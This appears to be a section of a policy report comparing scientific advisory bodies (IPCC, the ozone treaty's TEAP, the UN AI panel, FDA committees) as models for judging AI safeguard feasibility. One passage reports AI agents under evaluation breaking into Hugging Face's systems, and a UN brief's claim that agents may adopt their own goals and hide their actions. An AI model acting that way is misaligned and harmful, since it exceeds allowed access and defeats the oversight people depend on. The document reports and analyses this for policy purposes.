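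Information can pass one test and fail another. The theorem about watermarks is credible but not very salient to a rule that doesn't require an unremovable mark. Nvidia's engineers could give a credible and salient account of what its chips can do, but critics would question the account's legitimacy if nobody else had a say. The tests mostly predict whether people will use advice. Only credibility bears on whether the advice is true, and even credibility is fallible, because a whole field can share a mistaken standard of plausibility.

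### Who draws the line between science and policy?

Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, presents boundary organisations as a way to link science and politics while keeping the border between them stable. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of scientific advice, argues that no fixed set of methods separates science from everything else, so scientists and officials negotiate the border, deciding case by case which questions belong to each. Guston and colleagues cite her finding that blurring the border can produce better policy than insisting on it. Allegra (2026), in *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions*, follows her in treating advice as both a scientific and a political activity.

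Because "infeasible" can also mean "too expensive", an adviser who uses the word without explanation may be making the minister's decision.

After the "mad cow" crisis of 1996, the EU tried to separate scientific advice from political decisions more firmly. Under the old system, as Allegra describes it, small groups of scientists with industry ties advised institutions that both protected consumers and promoted trade. Officials then presented their decisions as if they were based on science alone. The EU created a new food safety authority to assess risks and left the decisions to the European Commission. It stressed that the new experts were independent but didn't specify whether it meant independent of companies or of politicians.

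*Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* criticises the whole concept of boundary organisations and questions whether it fits international bodies well. The paper argues that in such bodies, politics is more likely to change the science than science is to change the politics. The IPCC provides evidence both for and against that view.

### The climate panel

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Governments nominate experts, who choose and evaluate published studies, write drafts, take comments from governments and other experts, and revise. For the most recent full assessment, nearly 800 experts reviewed more than 66,000 articles and received 200,000 comments, according to *Science for transformative change* (2024). The IPCC easily meets Guston's conditions. Scientists and negotiators both use its reports and take part in making them,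 and the authors have to satisfy expert reviewers as well as governments.

#### Line-by-line approval

Each major report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which all 195 member governments must approve line by line. When a delegation objects to a line, delegates and authors work on it until they find wording that every delegation will accept. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, so governments can soften or delete a finding more easily than they can reverse it.

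*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in having governments approve summaries of scientific assessments. Governments that have approved a summary find it hard to disown later, and the IPCC's assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. But approval takes time and brings political negotiation into a scientific document. In 2014, for example, governments approving the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the data stayed in the underlying report. Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors, complained publicly about the process.

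An official can therefore learn more from what a summary includes than from what it leaves out. If a country whose economy depends on oil accepts a sentence about the harm from burning it, that is close to a statement against the country's own interest. But a missing sentence is weak evidence that the science was doubtful, because one government may have objected to it for its own reasons. The chapters, which governments do not edit line by line, are a better guide to what the scientists thought.

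One IPCC expert interviewed for *Science for transformative change* placed this agreement among governments "somewhere on the spectrum from remarkable to miraculous". All 18 experts interviewed drew a clear line between science and policy, but none defined either term, roughly as Jasanoff would predict. About 60 people were invited to take part, so those who agreed may think better of the IPCC than their colleagues do.

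#### Words for uncertainty

IPCC authors attach standard terms to their main findings. Their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, depends on the strength of the evidence and how well it agrees. If they can also estimate a probability, they express it on a separate scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
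| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence in an estimate is different from the likelihood being estimated. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Likewise, an AI panel might have high confidence that a safeguard is unlikely to survive a determined attack, because many testers have broken it, but low confidence in any estimate for a safeguard that nobody has attacked.

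The IPCC's likelihood terms, such as "likely", can mislead readers who don't see the numbers. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the probabilities next to the words helps. The ranges are also too wide to calculate a Brier score from. "Likely", for example, covers any probability from two in three to certainty.

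#### Rating feasibility along six dimensions

The IPCC devised a method for rating the feasibility of different responses to climate change for its 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*. It defined feasibility as the degree to which people consider a goal or response "possible and/or desirable", which combines a technical question with a moral one. The ratings cover six dimensions, which partly separates the two questions. The right-hand column below adapts each dimension to AI safeguards.

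| Dimension | Examples of what the IPCC asked | A similar question about an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | Is there enough land and material? | Does any physical or mathematical limit rule it out? |
| Environmental and ecological | What would it do to air, water and wildlife? | How much extra energy would it use? |
| Technological | Is it mature, simple and easy to expand? | Has it worked at scale and against attackers? |
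| Economic | What would it cost, and who would pay? | Could small developers afford it? |
| Socio-cultural | Would the public accept it? | Would users accept the loss of privacy? |
| Institutional | Do governments have the laws and staff for it? | Could the regulator check compliance? |

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* used published research to assess each option, such as wind power or restoring forests, on several indicators within each dimension of feasibility. It rated whether each indicator could block the option, had a mixed or neutral effect, or posed no barrier, and then averaged the ratings within each dimension. It left a rating blank if there was too little research, and noted how ratings might change in different circumstances. It didn't combine the dimensions into one score, and it declined to give a simple yes or no on whether the world could hold warming to 1.5°C.

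This method would have improved the argument over chip location checks. It could have replaced "potentially infeasible" with a statement that the technology faced few barriers for cooperative customers, that the cost was modest, and that nobody knew whether inspectors could catch uncooperative ones.

This rating method has two weaknesses for a regulator of AI. First, an average can hide a fatal problem. Suppose an indicator counts as 1 if it could block an option, 2 if it is mixed and 3 if it poses no barrier. A safeguard with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1 averages 2.5, which looks good even if the single barrier is enough to stop it. A regulator should therefore see the worst score as well as the average. Second, the ratings describe barriers without giving the chance that anyone will overcome them by a particular date, so nobody can check later whether the ratings were right.

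#### Carbon removal

Critics say that the IPCC relied on technology that nobody had shown to work at the necessary scale. Most of the computer scenarios that met the world's temperature goals assumed that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, often by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the resulting carbon dioxide underground. In the 2018 report, every pathway that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot included removing 100 billion to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters had warned in 2016 that relying on such methods was an unjust gamble.

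The assumption came partly from how the models handle costs. Most of them calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $100 cost in 50 years counts as only about $9 today. Removing carbon in 2070 can therefore look much cheaper than cutting emissions now, even if nobody is sure the removal will work.

The IPCC's defenders reply that it assesses published scenarios and doesn't choose the assumptions behind them. The 2018 report said openly that large-scale carbon removal was unproven and that relying on it was a major risk. One of its four illustrative pathways used much less energy and needed no removal beyond what forests and land could provide. This is a good answer to the charge that the IPCC hid the problem, but a weaker one to the charge that it encouraged complacency, because a negotiator who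 sees dozens of pathways reaching a target may conclude that the target is achievable. An official assessing any plan for safe AI should ask which of its safeguards already exist.

#### Ice sheets

Critics say the IPCC was too cautious in its warnings about sea-level rise. In 2007, it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future rapid acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because published models could not yet represent it. That year, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention away from more extreme possibilities. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues later suggested that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint.

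Defenders of the 2007 summary point out that it disclosed the omission and didn't rule out a larger sea-level rise. They add that the IPCC had no sound basis for a number. But many readers remember a range and forget the sentence that qualifies it. In 2021, the IPCC added to its main projections, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. This let its scientists report a severe possibility without pretending to agree on how likely it was.

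The IPCC may have been too optimistic about carbon removal and too restrained about the danger of rapid ice loss, so no single correction would fix both problems. Its reliance on published research contributed to both, because hundreds of published scenarios included carbon removal but hardly any usable models included rapid ice loss. An AI panel that relied on published research would be at greater risk of such errors, because companies leave many of their results unpublished.

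### The ozone treaty's engineers

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. Industry used these chemicals in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and to clean electronic circuits. Governments wanted to know how much further they could cut this use, so they set up what became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Each of its committees studied one group of uses, and many committee members were engineers at companies that made or used the chemicals.

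In their first assessment, in 1989, these engineers found that industry could technically cut its use of the controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Officials who judged the engineers' claims by their incentives would have expected them to call substitutes infeasible. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996, a deadline those countries largely met.

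One reason was that the companies didn't all want the same answer. A chemical manufacturer with a new substitute to sell would gain from a ban on the old product. Electronics companies bought CFCs but didn't make them, so they cared more about cleaning circuit boards reliably than about which liquid they used. The treaty also already existed, so companies could no longer hope to avoid restrictions altogether, and their engineers had good reason to attend meetings where they could learn which substitutes worked for other companies.

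The questions were also narrow. An engineer who claimed that nothing else could clean a particular circuit board was talking to others who cleaned similar boards and could try an alternative in their own factories. Suppose an engineer claims that a CFC has no substitute, and four committee members would gain if one replaced it. If the claim is false, each member has a 50% chance of knowing about a substitute and saying so, so the chance that all four stay silent is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the claim is true, they have nothing to report. Silence is therefore 16 times as likely if the claim is true, and an official who started at even odds would become 94% confident in it. This assumes that the four find out independently. Silence from four members who would all lose money by speaking would be very weak evidence.

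Governments also limited the harm from misjudging feasibility by allowing exemptions. A use could be exempted if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers received such exemptions for years. Officials could therefore set an early phase-out date for almost all users without proving that every use had a substitute. TEAP advised on the exemptions, but governments decided whether to grant them.

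The engineers' interests still did some harm. Chemical companies were best at making chemicals similar to the ones they already sold, and much of the market moved to substitutes that still damaged the ozone layer, though less, or that warmed the climate. Governments later had to restrict those too. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer developed a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, which most of the industry had dismissed because they can catch fire. Hydrocarbon refrigerators are now common.

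Agreement was harder on methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone. Its makers and many of the farmers who used it wanted to keep it, so fewer members had a commercial reason to promote alternatives. Richer countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but American growers kept receiving exemptions for more than a decade.

AI regulators could copy the parts of TEAP that made self-interested experts useful. A committee on chip location checks might include engineers from Nvidia, a rival chip designer, a cloud company that rents out chips and a company that sells location technology. It would answer one question at a time, such as whether a named chip could respond to a landmark server after a software update. Committees on security would have a harder job than TEAP did, because they would have to account for people trying to defeat the measures, a problem TEAP did not face with new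 refrigerants.

### A hand-picked climate group

In 2025, the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to review the effects of greenhouse gases. All five were known for disputing parts of mainstream climate science. His department published their report in July, on the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. More than 85 scientists answered with a critique of over 400 pages. Two advocacy groups sued, and Wright dissolved the panel in September. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings.

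The ruling concerned the procedure and didn't settle whether the report was right. But the procedure affects how much an official can learn from the report. The five had relevant careers and doctorates, so checking their credentials would have revealed little wrong. However, a minister who already knows what each candidate thinks can find five who agree, whether or not they are correct. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is almost no evidence that they are right.

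### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its mandate is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It publishes a report every year and can issue shorter briefs on subjects of its choice. It is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

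More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist who also runs a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Minkara reports that their terms run until February 2029.

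| | IPCC | TEAP | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate them and IPCC officers select the authors | Governments nominate them and the treaty's members or the panel's chairs appoint them | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The panel | The panel |
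| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | Four years, with annual updates | One year |
| Main question | What does research show about climate change? | Can a named use do without a named chemical? | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? |

The AI panel is therefore much faster than the IPCC. It needs to be, because an assessment that took seven years would describe systems that nobody used any more. According to the panel's July 2026 report, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

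The panel also has weaker ties to both of its principals. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration, but richer countries firmly opposed this. Oweke adds that the founding resolution didn't set out how the panel should make its rules. The panel has to write its own, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all the member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval.

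In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested another compromise. The panel's core experts would have had no direct ties to industry or government, though people from industry could have joined working groups. A council of 40 states would have approved the annual report and could have changed its wording only by a two-thirds vote. Any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote. That would have made disagreements visible without letting one government block a sentence.

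#### Does it judge feasibility?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the executive summary, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, will follow instructions. In a table on misuse, the panel rates companies that keep their models private as the most able to prevent it, but calls that ability "currently insufficient". For models that anyone can download, the panel rates the developer's ability as "almost none", because other people can retrain them for malicious purposes.

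Any of these feasibility claims may be right, but the panel doesn't rate them the way the IPCC rated its climate options. Nobody can test the claim that reliable methods are lacking until the panel says how reliable a method must be. "Currently insufficient" depends on how much misuse a government will tolerate. "Almost none" is close to a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't specify how much skill or money an attacker would need. None of the passages gives a probability or a date for when this might change. Regulators can use them as a list of unsolved problems, but not to judge whether a particular rule is too demanding.

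Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. They want the report to describe competing views and use calibrated terms for uncertainty. This would matter for the entry on downloadable models, for example, because one member is a research director at Meta, which has released such models. If that member agreed that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, an official could give the agreement more weight because it goes against Meta's interests, but the report doesn't show who agreed.

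The panel also depends on evidence that companies control. It warns in its report that developers largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on similar evidence for its claims about what AI can do, without explaining how it corrects for where that evidence comes from.

#### The Hugging Face brief

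In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first brief, published on 21 September. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

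The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents understand them and can plan around them. But the next sentence of the release makes the much stronger claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If the panel had to attach a standard term to each finding, it would have to choose between these two positions.

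Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the brief blames the AI agents for OpenAI's conduct. In their view, the agents did what their design made likely, since OpenAI gave them a fixed goal and enforced few limits. They would rather see courts hold companies liable than wait for a technical fix. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it.

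This dispute affects which rules look feasible. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to give an agent the right goals, the remedy depends on unsolved research, and a rule requiring it might be impossible to meet. But if the main problem is a poorly secured test, companies can already buy some of the remedies, such as access controls and monitoring. Both descriptions can be true of the same incident, as the panel's own press release suggests. So an official can ask which safeguards would have stopped this break-in, and which of them would still work against a more capable agent.

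#### Who is independent of whom?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce among its members in *Panel Members*, along with a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

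Four members can't outvote 36, but in a body that works by consensus, a few objections may be enough to soften a sentence. Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that the panel had not explained how it settled disagreements or what counted as consensus. It had named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. It had not published its members' individual interests either. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had an interest of her own to declare, because she had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

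Other scientific bodies handle experts' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, which suits committees that judge individual drugs. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. A standing committee at the IPCC reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish individual declarations and to have a committee that can exclude members from particular discussions.

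On 25 September, four days after the Hugging Face brief, Ahmed reported in a Byline Times investigation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose work the panel had assessed (*UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026). According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

It isn't obvious which way these conflicts would bias a report. Donors who want an AI company to succeed might prefer a reassuring one, while donors who also fund AI safety work might prefer an alarming one. The brief embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence against a bias towards reassurance. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that startling stories about what AI agents do also advertise how powerful those agents are.

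The UN says in the panel's FAQ that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. If the panel follows these rules, governments can't edit its conclusions as they edit the IPCC's summaries. The rules do less to limit the influence of companies and donors, because people outside the panel can't allow for interests they can't see. Even with disclosure, readers may not discount the panel's findings by the right amount, as the coin-jar experiment suggested.

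The secretariat's position is also awkward. Oweke reports that member states didn't want to entrust it to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda. Yet the office and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinate the secretariat. In the press release for the July report, issued by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Gill described the realities set out in the report as "independently verified", although the panel's job is to summarise existing research, not to verify it.

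TEAP's record suggests that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can keep its members from industry, but TEAP benefited from companies that stood to gain when a substitute worked. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce compete with one another, but each would probably have to pay for most new safeguards, so if none of them disputed a claim that a safeguard was infeasible, that would be weak evidence for the claim. The panel could use its existing powers to form working groups and consult outside experts to ask a mix of developers, customers and security-tool companies narrow questions about individual safeguards. It could publish the answers with its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

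## Drug advisory committees

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has publicly asked outside experts narrow questions about companies' claims. A company applying to sell a new drug claims that the drug works and is safe enough for a stated use. The agency's scientists review the evidence, and in difficult cases the FDA also consults an advisory committee of these experts. FDA officials can then watch the committee test the claim before deciding whether to accept it.

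### How a meeting works

The FDA has more than 30 of these committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The two that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Each committee may also have a non-voting member who represents industry. The FDA can add temporary members who know the disease or drug in question.

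Before a meeting, the company and FDA staff normally each write an analysis of the same trial data. According to the blog Eye on FDA, the company usually presents its case first, then the staff present their findings, and then members of the public comment. The committee then discusses the FDA's questions and votes on one or more of them. Members can question both the company and the staff. The agency makes the final decision and may disregard the vote.

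An official who couldn't reanalyse a trial can still learn a lot from a committee meeting. If the company and the staff report the same rate of a side effect, the official can treat that number as settled. If their numbers differ, members will ask why, and a layperson can often follow the answer, for example that the company left out patients who dropped out early. The transcript is public, so anyone can apply Anderson's test for repetition by checking whether the company kept repeating its conclusion without answering an objection.

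Unlike the jurors in Levett and Kovera's experiment, officials also don't have to spot flaws by themselves, because other specialists do most of the checking and can explain their votes.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the agency eventually did, and the two matched 88% of the time. The results for new drugs show that whether the FDA was stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on how long after the vote one looks.

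| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a vote against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, only 5 of the supported drugs were still unapproved, and the agency had approved 20 of the opposed ones. The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, so the agency wasn't overruling its advisers in every case. But it rarely asked a committee to review the new evidence.

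*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and followed each decision for only a year. It found that when the FDA and its advisory committees disagreed, the FDA was less likely than the committees to approve a product. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the FDA was stricter than the committee's vote in 62 cases but later approved 29 of the new products involved.

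A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the votes were right. Daval and colleagues note that the members may have persuaded the agency or merely predicted its decision. The agency may also have arranged some meetings to get the answer it wanted. To measure the committees' accuracy, researchers would have to compare the votes with how well the drugs worked in later trials.

### Members with financial ties

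Many of the doctors who know most about a new drug have worked for the company that makes it. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) tested whether committee members with such ties voted differently. The data covered 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

Pham-Kanter reported the results as odds ratios, which compare a group's odds of voting for the sponsor (the company whose drug is under review) with the odds for members who have no ties. The last column below converts these ratios into probabilities, using a made-up 60% chance that a member without ties votes for the sponsor.

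| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Members with ties only to the sponsor favoured it more than members without ties did. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from members without ties. This may be because someone who works for several rival companies has less to gain from the success of any one of them.

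A rule that bans all ties would therefore exclude many people who show no measurable bias. The FDA could get much of the benefit by excluding those who advise only the sponsor. But *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest* is weaker support for allowing everyone with several ties to serve. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75 for that group's odds ratio of 1.16. This range includes the 1.49 found for members tied only to the sponsor, so the two groups may differ less than the estimates suggest. The study also can't show that money changed anyone's vote, because a company may hire experts who already believe in its drug.

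Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that a later paper argued that conflicts of interest make little practical difference to the outcome of votes. Both findings can be true, because if one member of 11 has a 69% chance of voting for the sponsor instead of 60%, the sponsor gains less than a tenth of a vote on average. That member might still sway colleagues during the discussion, which a count of votes would not show.

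Strict conflict-of-interest rules may also exclude expertise. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises the possibility that members with ties to industry know more about the subject. The loss would be largest in fields where most specialists work with companies. According to GAO, the FDA's cancer committee lost 57 of 673 invited members to conflicts of interest between June 2018 and September 2024, while the opioid committees lost 15 of 496 over a slightly longer period. The FDA also granted the cancer committee 24 waivers, which let members with a conflict take part because the agency needs their expertise or considers their stake too small to matter.

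Outsiders can't easily judge whether the agency draws this line well. Members report their own interests, and FDA officials told GAO that they don't check other sources. More than 13 years after a law required it, the agency had not finalised guidance on how it decides who has a financial conflict. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to members who speak for patients and consumers. Some of these members belong to groups that drug companies fund.

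### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute between the FDA and a committee concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2019 Biogen stopped two nearly identical trials because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data then showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose made no difference in the other trial.

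The committee met in November 2020. This time, the FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document, so members did not receive two fully separate analyses, although they did receive a dissenting review by an FDA statistician. The consumer group CSPI (2024) told the agency that such documents should be independent. It cited a congressional investigation, which found that the FDA had worked closely with Biogen for months before the meeting and given the company draft text of the FDA's own review.

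The FDA asked whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no, and the other was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval. This let the agency rely on a surrogate, an effect that is easier to measure than the benefit patients care about and stands in for it. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, and the FDA judged that this was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline. It had not asked the committee to consider approval on that basis, so it could maintain that it had not contradicted the vote.

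Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said this might be the "worst approval decision" by the FDA he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Kesselheim and Daval later co-wrote the study of 409 meetings.

The FDA had required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the new trial, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

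The withdrawal doesn't prove the committee right, because Biogen never finished the trial that could have settled the question. Lecanemab, a similar drug, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, and a committee supported it unanimously in 2023, so the surrogate measure may have had some value. But the committee had objected that Biogen hadn't shown a benefit from its own drug, and the company never supplied that evidence.

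### Fewer committees and more invited panels

The FDA was already consulting advisory committees less often before the second Trump administration. Committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6% of those approved in 2021. The decline then became much steeper. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counts 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024.

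George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, made the case for this change in September 2025. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports his view that meetings on individual drugs were "a tremendous amount of work" for the agency and companies. He also called them redundant, because the FDA had begun publishing its letters explaining rejections. He preferred to ask committees general questions, such as which outcome to measure in trials of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another FDA official later complained to reporters that committees were slow and that their members "do not do their homework".

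Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who heads CSPI, replied that a rejection letter explains a decision after the agency has made it, whereas a committee gives advice beforehand. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said it was extremely useful for the agency's staff to hear what other experts thought before deciding. Tidmarsh's suggestion about general questions is good because one answer can guide many companies. But if committees considered only general questions, no outside expert would check in public whether a particular drug met the standard.

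The FDA went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since three or more departures would occur about 9% of the time even if the true rate were still 16%.

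In 2025 the FDA also held five meetings of a new kind, called expert panels, which it describes as roundtables where independent scientists review the latest evidence and offer recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim object that the panellists attend only once, give short individual talks and don't answer the agency's questions as a group. They add that nobody screens the panellists for conflicts of interest beforehand, and that many seem to have been chosen because their known views match those of the agency's leaders. After one panel discussed hormone treatments for menopause, the commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency's decision to remove a prominent warning was "based on" the panel.

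*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) describes the legal dispute. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires open meetings and published documents when the government seeks advice from an outside group. But a 1993 appeals court ruling applied it only to people who advise "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA describes the panels as letting individuals offer recommendations, which Daval and Kesselheim consider an attempt to exploit that loophole, though they think a court might reject it. Whatever a court decided, an official would learn little from agreement among hand-picked panellists, for the same reason as with the Energy Department's climate group.

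The agency has since partly reversed course. It scheduled its first committee meeting on specific drugs in nine months for 30 April 2026. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) called this a restart only "in a narrow sense". By July, Makary had left, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had decided to restore the routine use of committees.

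The FDA asked a committee about peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments. Seven members had ties to peptide businesses, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026), and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency's own staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026) reports that the committee narrowly backed broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. Although one biased member seldom changes a result, several could easily decide a close vote.

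In September 2026, the FDA called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work and invited people across the country to apply for vacancies (FDA, 2026). Three officials had told Lawrence in March that the White House now had to approve new members, so who gets those seats may matter more than how many meetings the agency holds. The agency's leadership has also changed again, and on 1 December *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

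### What carries over to AI

A regulator could hold a similar meeting about an AI safeguard. If a company claimed that nobody could make unlearning robust, it would submit its test results, and the regulator's staff would write their own analysis of them. Outside specialists would then question the company and the staff in public and vote on whether the results supported the claim.

The aducanumab case suggests that regulators should ask the panel about the grounds on which they actually intend to decide. They should also ask whether each measurement is a good surrogate for safety. For example, a model's score on a fixed set of dangerous questions is a surrogate for what a determined attacker could get from the model, much as amyloid was a surrogate for patients' memory.

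Pham-Kanter's finding about members with several ties may not apply to AI. A drug's failure may benefit its maker's rivals, but a safety rule may cost every AI developer money. Ties to several developers would balance one another only on questions where those developers' interests conflict, such as whether one company's safeguard works better than another's.

Drug reviewers also have powers that most AI regulators lack. They receive the full trial data, including results for individual patients. They can refuse approval until a company runs another trial, because the law puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA has similar powers over AI sold as a medical device, though it clears many devices on much less evidence than it requires for a new drug.

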